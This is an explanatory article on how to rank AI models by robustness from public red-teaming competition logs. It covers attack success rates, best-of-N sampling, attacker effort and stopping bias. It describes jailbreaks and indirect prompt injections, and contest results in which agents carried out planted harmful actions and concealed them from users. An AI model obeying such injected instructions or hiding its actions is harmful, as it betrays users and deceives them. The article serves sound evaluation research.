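# Ranking AI models by robustness when attackers' effort is uneven

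## What an attack log records and what a ranking should estimate

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. With AI models, it mostly means writing text that gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden, such as giving instructions for a crime or sending one customer's records to another. Developers train their models to refuse such requests and put filters around the models. An attack that gets past these safeguards is a *jailbreak*. In an *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent will read while working for someone else.

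Anyone can sign up to attack models in a public red-teaming competition. The organiser puts several models online under false names, lists the forbidden outcomes that participants should try to cause, and pays prizes for success. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, has run such competitions since September 2024. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the October 2026 contest, with $300,000 in prizes, was the company's largest up to then. By early December 2026, Gray Swan's public record of its tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, listed 19 competitions, 147 models and 8.5 million conversations.

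Competitions of this kind produce leaderboards. The newest on the tracker covers 24 models and gives each a break rate per attempt, from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates depend partly on each model's *robustness*, that is, how hard it is to make the model misbehave. They also depend on the participants, who largely decide for themselves what to attack and for how long.

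### From rows to a success rate

A ranking is computed from a log with one row for each attack. Here are ten invented rows from one evening. The two models, Alder and Birch, are both deployed as a shop's assistant. In the "refund" scenario, the attacker tries to get a refund without a receipt. In the "address" scenario, the attacker tries to get another customer's address.

| Row | Attacker | Model | Scenario | Time | Text | Verdict |
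|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Alder | refund | 19:02 | text 1 | not submitted |
| 2 | Ana | Alder | refund | 19:06 | text 2 | break |
| 3 | Ben | Birch | refund | 19:10 | text 3 | not submitted |
| 4 | Ben | Birch | refund | 19:15 | text 4 | no break |
| 5 | Ben | Birch | refund | 19:31 | text 5 | not submitted |
| 6 | Ana | Alder | address | 19:33 | text 6 | break |
| 7 | Cal | Birch | address | 19:40 | text 7 | not submitted |
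| 8 | Cal | Birch | address | 19:44 | text 8 | not submitted |
| 9 | Cal | Alder | refund | 19:50 | text 9 | not submitted |
| 10 | Cal | Birch | address | 20:05 | text 10 | break |

Each row of the log is an *attempt*, which is one attack that one person sent to one model on one scenario. A *scenario* is a fixed task with a forbidden outcome. In some contests, attackers see the model's response before deciding whether to ask for a verdict, and an attempt for which they ask is a *submission*. A judge (a program, another language model or a human expert) checks the response against the scenario's criteria. If the forbidden outcome occurred, the attempt is a *break*. *Effort* is whatever an attacker spends on a target, and it can be measured in attempts, hours, money or computation. Attempts are the easiest to count in this log.

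The *attack success rate* is the number of breaks divided by the number of attempts. Attackers broke Alder in two of four attempts (50%) and Birch in one of six (17%), so a leaderboard would rank Birch as more robust.

The break rate depends heavily on the denominator. Dividing the same breaks by submissions gives 100% for Alder and 50% for Birch. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 breaks in a real contest, which is 3.2% per attempt or 12.8% per submission. Three quarters of those attempts never received a verdict, and the per-attempt rate counts them as failures because the attacker chose not to submit them.

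"Attempt" also means different things in different sources. Dziemian and colleagues count single interactions, and the tracker counts user messages. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier Gray Swan contest that calculates its rate per user session. A ten-message conversation that ends in one break would score 100% by session and 10% by message. Percentages from different contests are therefore not on the same scale, even before accounting for who the attackers were.

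In the invented log, Ana attacked only Alder and Ben attacked only Birch, because participants *choose their targets*. They also *leave*. Ana dropped the refund scenario as soon as she broke the model, and Ben gave up after three failures, so we don't know whether a fourth attempt would have worked. Participants are also *unequal in skill*. Ana succeeded in two of her three attempts and Ben in none of his. Cal, the only person who tried both models, broke Birch and failed against Alder, which is the reverse of the leaderboard's order, though he gave Birch three attempts and Alder one. If Ana had attacked Birch instead, the order of the two models' break rates might well have reversed.

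Real crowds behave in all three ways. Dziemian and colleagues warn that their participants could switch freely between models and scenarios, and that a small number of skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. Gray Swan reports 4,508 red teamers alongside its newest leaderboard, of whom 1,179, about a quarter, achieved at least one break. Kahn reports that the best performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne.

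### Success rates as estimates of something

Statisticians distinguish an *estimate*, the number a study produces, from the *estimand*, the exact quantity that number is supposed to estimate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers at Microsoft, applies this distinction to attack success rates. It begins with an imaginary clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. The difference between those rates describes only the patients in the trial. Saying that future patients would fare likewise is an inference, and calling the treatment superior is an evaluation, which also has to account for side effects and cost. Nobody would accept the evaluation if the trial had compared two-year survival in one group with three-year survival in the other. Adding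 more patients would not help, because the two groups would still be measured over different periods.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that red-teaming studies often make comparisons of this kind. This may be partly because few people write down the estimand. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of safety benchmarks, found that scoring schemes rarely specify what real-world quantity they approximate.

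Two conditions together are enough, on the argument of Chouldechova and colleagues, to make a comparison of success rates meaningful. The first they call *conceptual coherence*: the estimands must be such that comparing them would support the claim at issue. The other is *measurement validity*, which means that each success rate must actually measure its estimand. To state an estimand they use a *probabilistic threat model* with three components, written (s, D, C):

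- s is the success criterion, the rule by which an ideal judge who never erred would decide whether a response is undesirable.
- D is the goal distribution: which harmful requests the claim is about, and in what proportions.
- C stands for the conditions, meaning the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

A study has no access to s or D, so it uses a fallible judge in place of s and a finite list of requests in place of D. It also needs an aggregation rule, which turns the results of several tries at one request into a single success or failure. Once all of this is fixed, the estimand is a definite probability.

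The term "attack success rate" is used for two quite different estimands. In much of the research on automated attacks, it is a share of *goals*, and a request counts as a success if any of the tries at it worked. Competition leaderboards usually divide successes by attempts. The aggregation rule is easy to overlook because the name suggests a share of attacks.

### One try against the best of 392

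Chouldechova and colleagues take their main case from Huang and colleagues, who compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) searches automatically for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. Huang and colleagues' own method, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and samples many responses under different text-generation settings. They reported success rates of 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation.

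The two numbers come from very different procedures. For GCG, the researchers ran 500 search steps on each request and then generated one response. For Generation Exploitation, they generated eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues consider this close to checking whether the judge would have passed any of the 392.

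Suppose each response has a chance p of success, independently of the others. All K responses fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

For p = 1% and K = 392, the chance that every response fails is 0.99³⁹², or about 2%, so the chance of at least one success is about 98%. A test that samples 392 responses will therefore nearly always record a success on a request that the model refuses 99 times in 100, while a test that samples one response will nearly always record a failure. If p is only 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 392 responses is still about 32%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to show that a 1% chance grows to about 60% over 90 attempts.

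This doesn't prove that GCG is the better attack, because the 31% and the 89% measure different things. A more even comparison would count GCG as successful whenever any of 392 strings from its own search worked. The formula also may not describe attacks that adapt, as Nguyen and colleagues note. This matters for competitions because people read the refusal and change their approach, so p can rise from one attempt to the next, or fall as they run out of ideas.

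To see how much repetition alone had contributed, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on the same 100 requests and drew 49 responses from each of the 49 settings. On the 13B model the success rate of a single response stayed at about 20% under nearly all settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49, however, climbed steadily as the settings became more random. (On the smaller 7B chat model the single-response rate rose more noticeably too.)

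The reason is how the 20% is spread over the requests. If a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, the average success rate is 20%, and the share of requests that have succeeded at least once is still 20% after 49 tries. If every request instead has a 20% chance on each try, the average is also 20%, but after 49 tries more than 99.99% of the requests will have succeeded at least once. Making the settings more random moved the model part of the way from the first case towards the second, by raising many requests' chance of success from practically zero.

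In their last experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues revisited a large evaluation by Chu and colleagues, who gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per request but tried the baseline of plain requests only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline success rate was 31% and the best method reached 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each, at a highly random sampling setting, 83% succeeded at least once. They used a different judge, so the gap between 83% and 88% is not exact, but most of the best method's apparent advantage could have come from repeated tries. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect at an ordinary sampling setting. By the evaluator that was strictest for this model, none of 50 plain requests succeeded with one response each, and 25 succeeded with 100 responses each. Some of those 25 may be spurious, because the outputs included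 incoherent and unrelated text.

A persistent attacker can break a model without a clever attack. If one model on a leaderboard drew persistent attackers and another drew people who left after two tries, a ranking based on whether each model was ever broken would tend to favor the second, even if both were equally robust.

### Valid measurement, and what a competition changes

Even if the estimands are comparable, a comparison between models can mislead when the data measure something else. Chu and colleagues used ten requests to test OpenAI's rule on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly break the rule in one case, be borderline in seven, and plainly be allowed in two. A high success rate on those requests is therefore weak evidence that a model is unsafe. Judges can also create a false difference between models if they make more mistakes on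 one model's responses than on another's.

A comparison of models also needs a common goal distribution. If one model faces easier scenarios than another, the gap between their rates may only reflect the difference in scenarios. Models can face different scenarios even within a single contest. Three of the 13 models that Dziemian and colleagues tested could not process images, so they faced 29 scenarios while the others faced 37.

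The conditions, C, are the harder problem. In the studies that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise, an experimenter chose how many tries each method got, and a later experimenter can rerun the study with a different number. In an open competition, nobody sets the conditions. They depend on the skill, patience and interest of the people who happen to attack each model, and these can differ between models. The number of attempts can also depend on the outcome, as when an attacker stops at the first break. A success rate from such a log estimates the result of this crowd attacking this model in the way it happened to. The rates for two models are comparable only under further assumptions about the crowd.

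A competition log that records the attacker, scenario, time and verdict in every row lets an analyst go back and compute quantities other than the one on the leaderboard, though it can't supply the attempts that nobody made. This detail is a great advantage because, as Chouldechova and colleagues observe, problems of coherence and validity are often impossible to correct afterwards unless somebody has logged the experiment in fine detail. They had to run their own experiment for this reason.

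A single genuine break proves that a weakness exists, no matter who found it or how long it took. Those details become important when people count breaks to compare models.

### What a robustness ranking could mean

Here, p is the chance that a particular attacker breaks a particular model on a particular scenario in one attempt, and we assume for now that p stays constant. We can define at least four reasonable estimands from p, each of which needs a stated population of attackers and scenarios to average over.

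The *chance per attempt* is the plain average of p. It suits a deployed agent that reads thousands of outside documents, any of which might carry a single attack with no follow-up. A leaderboard's success rate approximates it only if the logged attempts are a fair sample of attackers and scenarios, with the same mix for every model.

The *share of attackers who succeed within a budget* of B attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᴮ. This measure suits a determined adversary who needs to succeed only once, and it requires a specified B. The attackers in the invented log had no common budget, but by a crude count the models tie, since one of the two people who attacked Alder broke it and one of the two who attacked Birch did too.

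The *expected effort to the first break* is 1/p attempts for a single attacker on a single scenario, or 100 attempts if p is 1%. A single attacker with no chance of success makes the average over many attackers infinite, so analysts may prefer a median. Effort can also be measured in money. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ranks models by what an attacker with FAR.AI's toolkit would pay to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The testers found one for under $300 on both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost above $14,000, which is a lower bound because the search ended without a success.

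The *share of scenarios ever broken* counts a scenario as lost once anyone has broken it. It shows how widely a model is vulnerable, but it grows with the crowd's total effort, so a model that attracts more attacks tends to look worse. It also cannot distinguish between models that have all been broken on every scenario. This happened in the contest that *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes, where every model scored 100%.

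These quantities can rank the same two models in opposite orders, even when the attackers are equally skilled and the judge is perfect. For example, two more invented models, Cedar and Elm, might be attacked on the same ten scenarios. Each attempt against Cedar has a 50% chance of success on one scenario and no chance on the other nine. Each attempt against Elm has a 2% chance of success on every scenario.

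| Quantity | Cedar | Elm | Harder to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance per attempt, averaged over scenarios | 5% | 2% | Elm |
| Share of attackers who succeed within 10 attempts on a scenario drawn at random | 10% | 18% | Cedar |
| Share of scenarios broken after 100 attempts on each, on average | 10% | 87% | Cedar |
| Expected attempts to the first break, for an attacker who knows the weakest scenario | 2 | 50 | Elm |

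Cedar is easier to break when attackers get up to five attempts on a random scenario, but Elm is easier to break when they get six or more. In the last row, Cedar is again easier to break, because an attacker who knows about its hole will target it. Which model is more robust depends on how many attempts attackers make and whether they can choose what to attack. More data would not settle this, because every figure in the table is already exact.

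Reversals of this kind occur in real data, at least between attack methods. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The attack that makes small random changes to the wording was behind after one attempt per request and ahead by the fifteenth. Nguyen and colleagues tested a rewriting attack on the open model Vicuna. It led another attack by 32 percentage points when it could use up to 25 responses and the other could use only one, but trailed by 50 points when each could use at most five. For the second comparison, they also cut the number of parallel searches in the rewriting attack, so the response limit alone does not explain the change.

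Feng and colleagues explain why such curves cross. They assume that the chance of an attempt succeeding varies from request to request according to a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β. For large N, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is then roughly a constant times N⁻ᵅ. The exponent α depends on how many requests have a chance close to zero. The more there are, the smaller α is and the more slowly further attempts break the remaining requests. With α = 0.4, making ten times as many attempts leaves about 40% of the unbroken requests still unbroken, while with α = 1 it leaves 10%. The average chance per attempt is α/(α + β), and since β can vary too, two models with the same average can have quite different exponents. Readers of a leaderboard that publishes only the average therefore can't tell which model would hold up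 better against attackers who keep trying.

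## Two public competitions and the rankings they published

Gray Swan has published enough about two of its competitions to show how a ranking by success rate is produced and where it can mislead. The first, the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, ran in spring 2025. The second, which Dziemian and colleagues describe, covered only indirect prompt injection. Its results appeared in March 2026.

### The 2025 Agent Red Teaming Challenge

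From 8 March to 6 April 2025, nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models from eight developers. Each model ran as an agent with simulated tools, for example as a medical clerk that could look up patients' records. The 44 scenarios covered leaks of confidential information, adoption of forbidden goals, prohibited content and prohibited actions. Some scenarios called for direct attacks in conversation with the agent, and others called for indirect prompt injection.

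The organisers hid the models' names, banned automated tools and added new scenarios in four weekly waves. AI judges gave verdicts immediately, and participants could appeal to human experts at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute co-sponsored the contest with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The official rules, Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, divide the $171,800 in prizes as follows:

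- $86,000 for the participants with the most breaks, counting each combination of participant, model and scenario once
- $45,000 shared out in proportion to the number of breaks
- $25,800 in bounties of $300, each for the first person to break every scenario of a wave on a given model
- $10,000 for finding harmless requests that the models wrongly refused
- $5,000 for the first 50 newcomers to achieve a break

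Prizes like these affect where participants direct their effort. Once participants had broken a model on one scenario, they earned no more points for breaking it there again, so they had good reason to move on. A newcomer who wanted $100 quickly had good reason to look for the weakest model. Five people tied at 924 breaks, presumably because they had run out of combinations of model and scenario that counted.

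Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard* ranks the models by breaks divided by attempts. Seven models keep their code names because their developers asked for anonymity.

| Rank | Model | Breaks | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 1,636 | 112,513 | 1.45% |
| 2 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,942 | 120,639 | 1.61% |
| 3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,838 | 99,401 | 1.85% |
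| 4 | GPT-4o | 2,434 | 100,527 | 2.42% |
| 5 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2,281 | 93,069 | 2.45% |
| 6 | o3 | 361 | 14,724 | 2.45% |
| 7 | o1 | 2,082 | 81,610 | 2.55% |
| 8 | GPT-4.5 preview | 2,461 | 95,301 | 2.58% |
| 9 | Spica | 3,191 | 106,809 | 2.99% |
| 10 | Arcturus | 3,491 | 105,241 | 3.32% |
| 11 | Command R | 3,891 | 104,326 | 3.73% |
| 12 | Pollux | 3,110 | 82,678 | 3.76% |
| 13 | Andromeda | 3,276 | 80,943 | 4.05% |
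| 14 | Castor | 3,393 | 83,693 | 4.05% |
| 15 | Grok 2 | 3,497 | 84,657 | 4.13% |
| 16 | o3-mini | 3,083 | 72,932 | 4.23% |
| 17 | Fomalhaut | 3,471 | 79,387 | 4.37% |
| 18 | Orion | 1,658 | 35,885 | 4.62% |
| 19 | o3-mini-high | 3,039 | 64,180 | 4.74% |
| 20 | Llama 3.1 405B | 3,403 | 57,904 | 5.88% |
| 21 | Pixtral Large | 4,112 | 65,982 | 6.23% |
| 22 | Llama 3.3 70B | 5,000 | 77,145 | 6.48% |
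| | All models | 62,650 | 1,819,546 | 3.44% |

These counts are slightly higher than those in the results announcement because the platform stayed open after the contest. The announcement listed 62,137 breaks in 1,797,957 attempts, with the models in the same order (Gray Swan, 2025).

Two models, o3 and Orion, joined late. The earliest bounty for o3 dates from 4 April, two days before the close, and o3 drew 14,724 attempts while six other models drew more than 100,000 each. If attempts are independent, 361 breaks in 14,724 attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 2.2% to 2.7%. That interval includes the rates of all the models ranked fourth to eighth, so o3's sixth place means little. Its attackers had also had up to four weeks to practise on the other models, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that the late start may have inflated o3's rate.

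Effort was also uneven among the other 20 models. Those with the lowest attack success rates tended to receive the most attempts, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between success rate and number of attempts (−1 would mean exactly opposite orders). The scoring rule probably explains part of this, since people could stop attacking a weak model as soon as they had broken it but had to keep trying against a strong one. If so, the number of attempts is partly a result of robustness, which makes it an awkward denominator for the success rate. Command R was broken 3,891 times and o3-mini-high only 3,039 times, but Command R ranks eight places higher because it received 104,326 attempts, compared with 64,180 for o3-mini-high.

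The bounties provide a second ranking from the same contest, by how long each model lasted before somebody had broken it on every scenario of a wave. For the first wave, this ranking agrees fairly well with the ranking by attack success rate (a rank correlation of 0.72 across the 20 models present from the start). Some models, however, rank very differently on the two measures. Spica, eighth of those 20 by attack success rate, was the second to be broken on every scenario. In the fourth wave, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached that point earlier than 16 of the 22 models, including Llama 3.1 405B, whose attack success rate was more than three times as high.

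These times depend heavily on what a few people chose to attack first. Five participants won 48 of the 86 bounties. The 50 highest scorers made half of all the breaks in the table (31,631, counting each combination of participant, model and scenario once), and the top 100 made nearly three quarters.

### The unexplained 12.7%

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also reports the 2025 results by type of attack. The average success rate was 5.7% for direct attacks, 27.1% for indirect attacks and 12.7% for both together, yet breaks made up only 3.4% of attempts.

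The 12.7% can't be an average of the models' own rates, even a weighted one, because it is higher than all of them. The paper's chart of those rates runs from 1.5% to 6.7%, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The paper defines the rate as breaks per user session. The chart nearly matches the leaderboard, so a "session" in the chart must be roughly what the leaderboard counts as an attempt. The paper's main text gives no separate denominator for the 12.7%.

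Giving each scenario equal weight, regardless of how many attempts it drew, does not explain the 12.7% average. Equal weighting could raise the average if the easiest scenarios were also the least attacked, but getting 12.7% from 5.7% and 27.1% would require about 33% of the weight to fall on indirect attacks, or 14.4 of the 44 scenarios. Fourteen scenarios would give 12.5%, and fifteen would give 13.0%.

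The other explanation is that the 12.7% rate has a smaller denominator than the total number of attempts. About 62,000 breaks at that rate imply a denominator of about 490,000, or 27% of the attempts. In the 2026 competition, participants submitted 25% of their attempts for a verdict, and 12.8% of those submissions were breaks. The 2025 figure is therefore most likely a rate per submission, but neither the paper's main text nor the leaderboard gives the number of submissions needed to confirm this.

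Per attempt, the rate was 3.4% in the earlier contest and 3.2% in 2026, though the two contests used different models and scenarios. Comparing the earlier contest's 12.7%, which is not a per-attempt rate, with the 3.2% would wrongly suggest a fourfold improvement.

The breakdown also reveals a weakness in the ranking. The leaderboard pools direct and indirect attacks, even though indirect attacks succeeded nearly five times as often. Two models could therefore be equally robust to each type of attack and still rank differently. If a third of the attempts on one model and half of those on the other were indirect, the success rates in the breakdown would give the first model an overall rate of 12.8% and the second 16.4%.

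### The 2026 indirect prompt injection competition

The second contest lasted three weeks and had $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, which covered tool use (such as managing email or shopping), coding, and computer use, where the agent operated a screen. The organisers used four of the scenarios only in a pilot, so the results and ranking cover the other 37.

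An attack counted as a break only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its reply kept the user from noticing. A program checked the action, and a language model checked the reply. The organisers asked for the developers' protective filters to be turned off and by default ran the models without extended reasoning, so the results apply to bare models rather than finished products.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5% in about 12,000 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, 8.5% in about 19,600. The models in between included Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3% and Kimi K2 at 4.8%. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in each of the 37 scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 13.

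Neither of the overall rates, 3.2% per attempt and 12.8% per submission, is a neutral measure. The per-submission rate leaves out attempts that participants recognised as failures, so it partly measures how well they judged their own results. If people submitted only near-certain successes against one model and unlikely ones against another, the two models' per-submission rates would differ for that reason alone. The per-attempt rate avoids this problem but counts every abandoned experiment as a failure.

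The definition of a break matters just as much. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those cases, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. Opus 4.5 hid the action in only 24% of the cases where it acted, so its published rate of 0.5% implies that it acted in roughly 2% of attempts. Gemini's rate is therefore 17 times that of Opus if a break requires concealment, and about eight times if the action alone is enough. Someone worried about an agent deleting files, whether or not it discloses the deletion, would care about the smaller ratio.

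A separate Gray Swan benchmark measured how often strong prompt injections succeeded against the same model within a fixed number of attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the success rate against Opus 4.5 was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had had the same independent 4.7% chance, the rate with a hundred would have been 99%. The lower figure suggests that the chance varies widely between attacks or tasks.

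### Who attacked what in 2026

The top 50 participants accounted for about 88% of the attempts and about the same share of submissions and breaks. They averaged about 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for each of the other 414.

This concentration doesn't necessarily distort the ranking. If the same 50 people lead all three counts, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else, and replacing heavy users with light ones would barely change a model's attack success rate. But averages for such broad groups can hide large differences between individuals. For instance, the organisers found that one participant contributed all the successful attacks in the largest group of near-identical ones.

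The models did not all compete under the same conditions either. GPT-5.1 joined at the start of the second wave, so its rate reflects only that wave's scenarios and attackers who had already practised. The three models without image support, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and SecAlign 70B, did not take part in any of the eight computer-use scenarios. A technical problem also made SecAlign 70B unavailable for part of the competition.

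The three models without image support were not tested on computer use, and their missing results could change comparisons considerably. Across all models, attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts in tool use, 3.1% in computer use and 2.5% in coding. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, the rate was 16.2% in computer use and 8.9% in tool use. The organisers calculate that Gemini would still come last without computer use, but by a much smaller margin.

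### Does the order reflect the models?

The organisers argue that differences in robustness come from the models and not from uneven attention, and they support this with two plots. One shows each model's attack success rate against the number of people who attacked it. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the models with higher attack success rates did not have more.

The plot makes it unlikely that Gemini 2.5 Pro came last because far more people attacked it. But the number of attackers can distort a count of scenarios ever broken more than a success rate per attempt. That rate depends on who the attackers were, how many attempts each made and which scenarios they picked. Suppose two equally robust models each draw 150 people, and skilled attackers succeed in 10% of attempts and the rest in 1%. If the skilled attackers make 5% of the attempts on the first model and half of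 those on the second, the success rates will be 1.45% and 5.5%, even though the organisers' plot would show the same number of attackers for both.

Thirteen models are also too few to establish that two quantities are unrelated. With 13 points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 in size to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level, so a moderate link between attention and success rate could easily go undetected. The organisers' comparison of success rates with science exam scores has the same problem, since its correlation of −0.31 (p = 0.3) is compatible with no relationship or with a fairly strong one.

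The other plot shows how each model's breaks accumulated as attempts came in. The order of the models stayed largely stable throughout, and the curves are close to straight lines, so unequal attempt totals distort the ratio of breaks to attempts very little. If the curves had flattened after the first few thousand attempts, a model with 20,000 attempts would have looked more robust than an identical one with 10,000, because a larger share of its attempts would have fallen on the flat part.

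Yet a straight line shows only that the rate was steady and doesn't explain why. If a weaker group of attackers had worked on one model throughout, that model's curve would also have been straight, but less steep. Because the horizontal axis counts attempts rather than days, the plot also lines up the first attempts on GPT-5.1, made by practised attackers, with the first attempts on other models, made by people new to the contest.

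The curves are not perfectly straight. The curves for Gemini 2.5 Pro, SecAlign 70B and Qwen3 VL 235B steepen somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because participants had found effective attacks and were reusing them. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 show sharp bends that coincide with the discovery of attack templates that worked on many models. The models had presumably not changed at those points, so the slope must depend partly on what attackers knew. The organisers reply that every model except GPT-5.1 had received at least as many attempts as it took for these bends to appear. Each of those models had therefore been attacked enough times for such a discovery, but the people who made the discoveries may not have attacked every model equally.

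*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) also concludes from the straight curves that more effort always produced more breaks. That holds for the crowd as a whole, but new people and new scenarios kept entering the count, so it doesn't follow that one person who keeps attacking one model will keep succeeding at the same rate.

Rerunning successful attacks on all the models gives the ranking some independent support. The broad order held, although Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer came last.

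The checks seem sufficient for the extremes of the ranking. If Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were equally robust, the 17-fold gap between them would mean that Gemini's attackers were 17 times as successful for reasons unrelated to the model, and the published figures show no sign of a difference that large. But the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%) could arise if Haiku's attackers were 30% more effective, and neither plot could show a difference that small.

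### The organisers' warnings and later rounds

Dziemian and colleagues are more cautious elsewhere in their paper, where they write that the absolute rates should not be used to measure security in real deployments because effort was uneven across models and attack strategies. They also call the rates an upper bound for single attacks, since participants could see the whole conversation and real attackers usually can't. They acknowledge that models and scenarios inevitably attract uneven attention in a contest of this size, and they want to design the next round to reduce this.

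Some companies with models in the ranking were also involved in the competition. Anthropic, which made the top-ranked model, proposed the competition and advised on its design and on the paper. Meta helped develop the scenarios, and OpenAI commented on the paper. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) contributed to the method of analysis. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that the models differed sharply in how many successful attacks people found. CAISI plans to use the data to advise on the design of future competitions.

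In March 2026 Dziemian announced quarterly updates with new scenarios and the latest models. Gray Swan has since held larger contests, including one in October 2026 that Kahn reports had more than seven times the prize money.

Gray Swan also uses attacks from its competitions in its own benchmarks. For chemical and biological misuse, it reports, for each of 54 models, the chance that a single attempt breaks the model. On the chemical benchmark in November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan, rather than a crowd, decides which attacks each model faces in these tests.

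## How stopping, giving up and repeating distort the counts

Participants in an open contest use their results so far to decide when to stop, give up or reuse an attack. The effect of each habit on the counts is easiest to see with invented attackers, because we can set their true chances of success in advance.

### Stopping at the first break

Suppose every attacker has the same chance p of breaking a model on each attempt, and stops at the first break. An attacker who needs n attempts then has a personal success rate of 1/n. With p = 10%, a tenth of the attackers succeed at once and score 100%. Another 9% succeed on the second attempt and score 50%, and 8.1% succeed on the third and score 33%. These attackers alone contribute 10 + 4.5 + 2.7 = 17.2 percentage points to the average personal rate, which is already well above the true 10%. Adding up the contributions for every n gives

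average personal rate = Σ (1/n) · p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = −p ln(p) / (1 − p),

which is 25.6% for p = 10%. The average comes out too high because lucky attackers stop early, and a record of one attempt counts as much as a record of forty.

The overstatement grows as models get harder to break:

| True chance per attempt | Average personal rate | Overstated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 1.4 |
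| 10% | 25.6% | 2.6 |
| 1% | 4.7% | 4.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 6.9 |

A model with a 10% chance of being broken on each attempt therefore looks about five and a half times as easy to break as one with a 1% chance, when it is actually ten times as easy. The models still rank in the right order if attackers follow the same stopping rule on all of them. But suppose attackers stop at the first break on a model with a 10% chance and make a fixed 20 attempts each on a model with a 20% chance. Their average success rates are then 25.6% and 20%, so the weaker model looks stronger.

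Pooling everyone's breaks and attempts, as Gray Swan's leaderboards do, avoids most of this problem. Each attacker contributes one break and, on average, 1/p attempts, so the pooled rate approaches p as the number of attackers grows. Under these assumptions, it still approaches p when some attackers give up, because every attempt has the same chance p of success, whatever happened before it.

A smaller bias remains when there are few breaks, and statisticians have known how to remove it since the 1940s. Haldane (1945), in *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling*, considered how to estimate the frequency of a type of blood cell. Counting 1,000 cells might give 20% ± 1.3, which is needlessly precise for many purposes, or 1% ± 0.31, which is too vague to rule out 2%. The alternative is to keep counting until a set number k of the cells has turned up, however many cells n that takes. Haldane (1945),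 in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, proved that the unbiased estimate is then

(k − 1) / (n − 1),

where "unbiased" means that the estimate would average out at p over many repetitions.

The correction discards the last attempt, which had to be a break because the count stopped there. Multiplying the probability that the k-th break comes on attempt n by (k − 1)/(n − 1) gives p, the chance of a break on each attempt, times the probability that break k − 1 comes on attempt n − 1. Those last probabilities add up to 1 over all n, so the expected value of the corrected estimate is p.

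An attacker who stops at the third break, on the 30th attempt, has a raw rate of 10% and a corrected rate of 2/29, or 6.9%. *Inverse Sampling for Nonasymptotic Sequential Estimation of Bounded Variable Means* (2007) warns that the raw rate's bias may be considerable when k, the number of breaks at which the attacker stops, is small. If each attempt has a true 10% chance of success, the raw rate averages 25.6% for k = 1, 16.5% for k = 2, 13.9% for k = 3 and 11.0% for k = 10.

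The formula is nearly useless for a single attacker who stops at the first break. It gives 0 if the attacker needed more than one attempt and 0/0 if the first attempt succeeded. Counting 0/0 as 1 keeps the estimate unbiased, but its average over all attackers is then just the share who succeeded on their first attempt.

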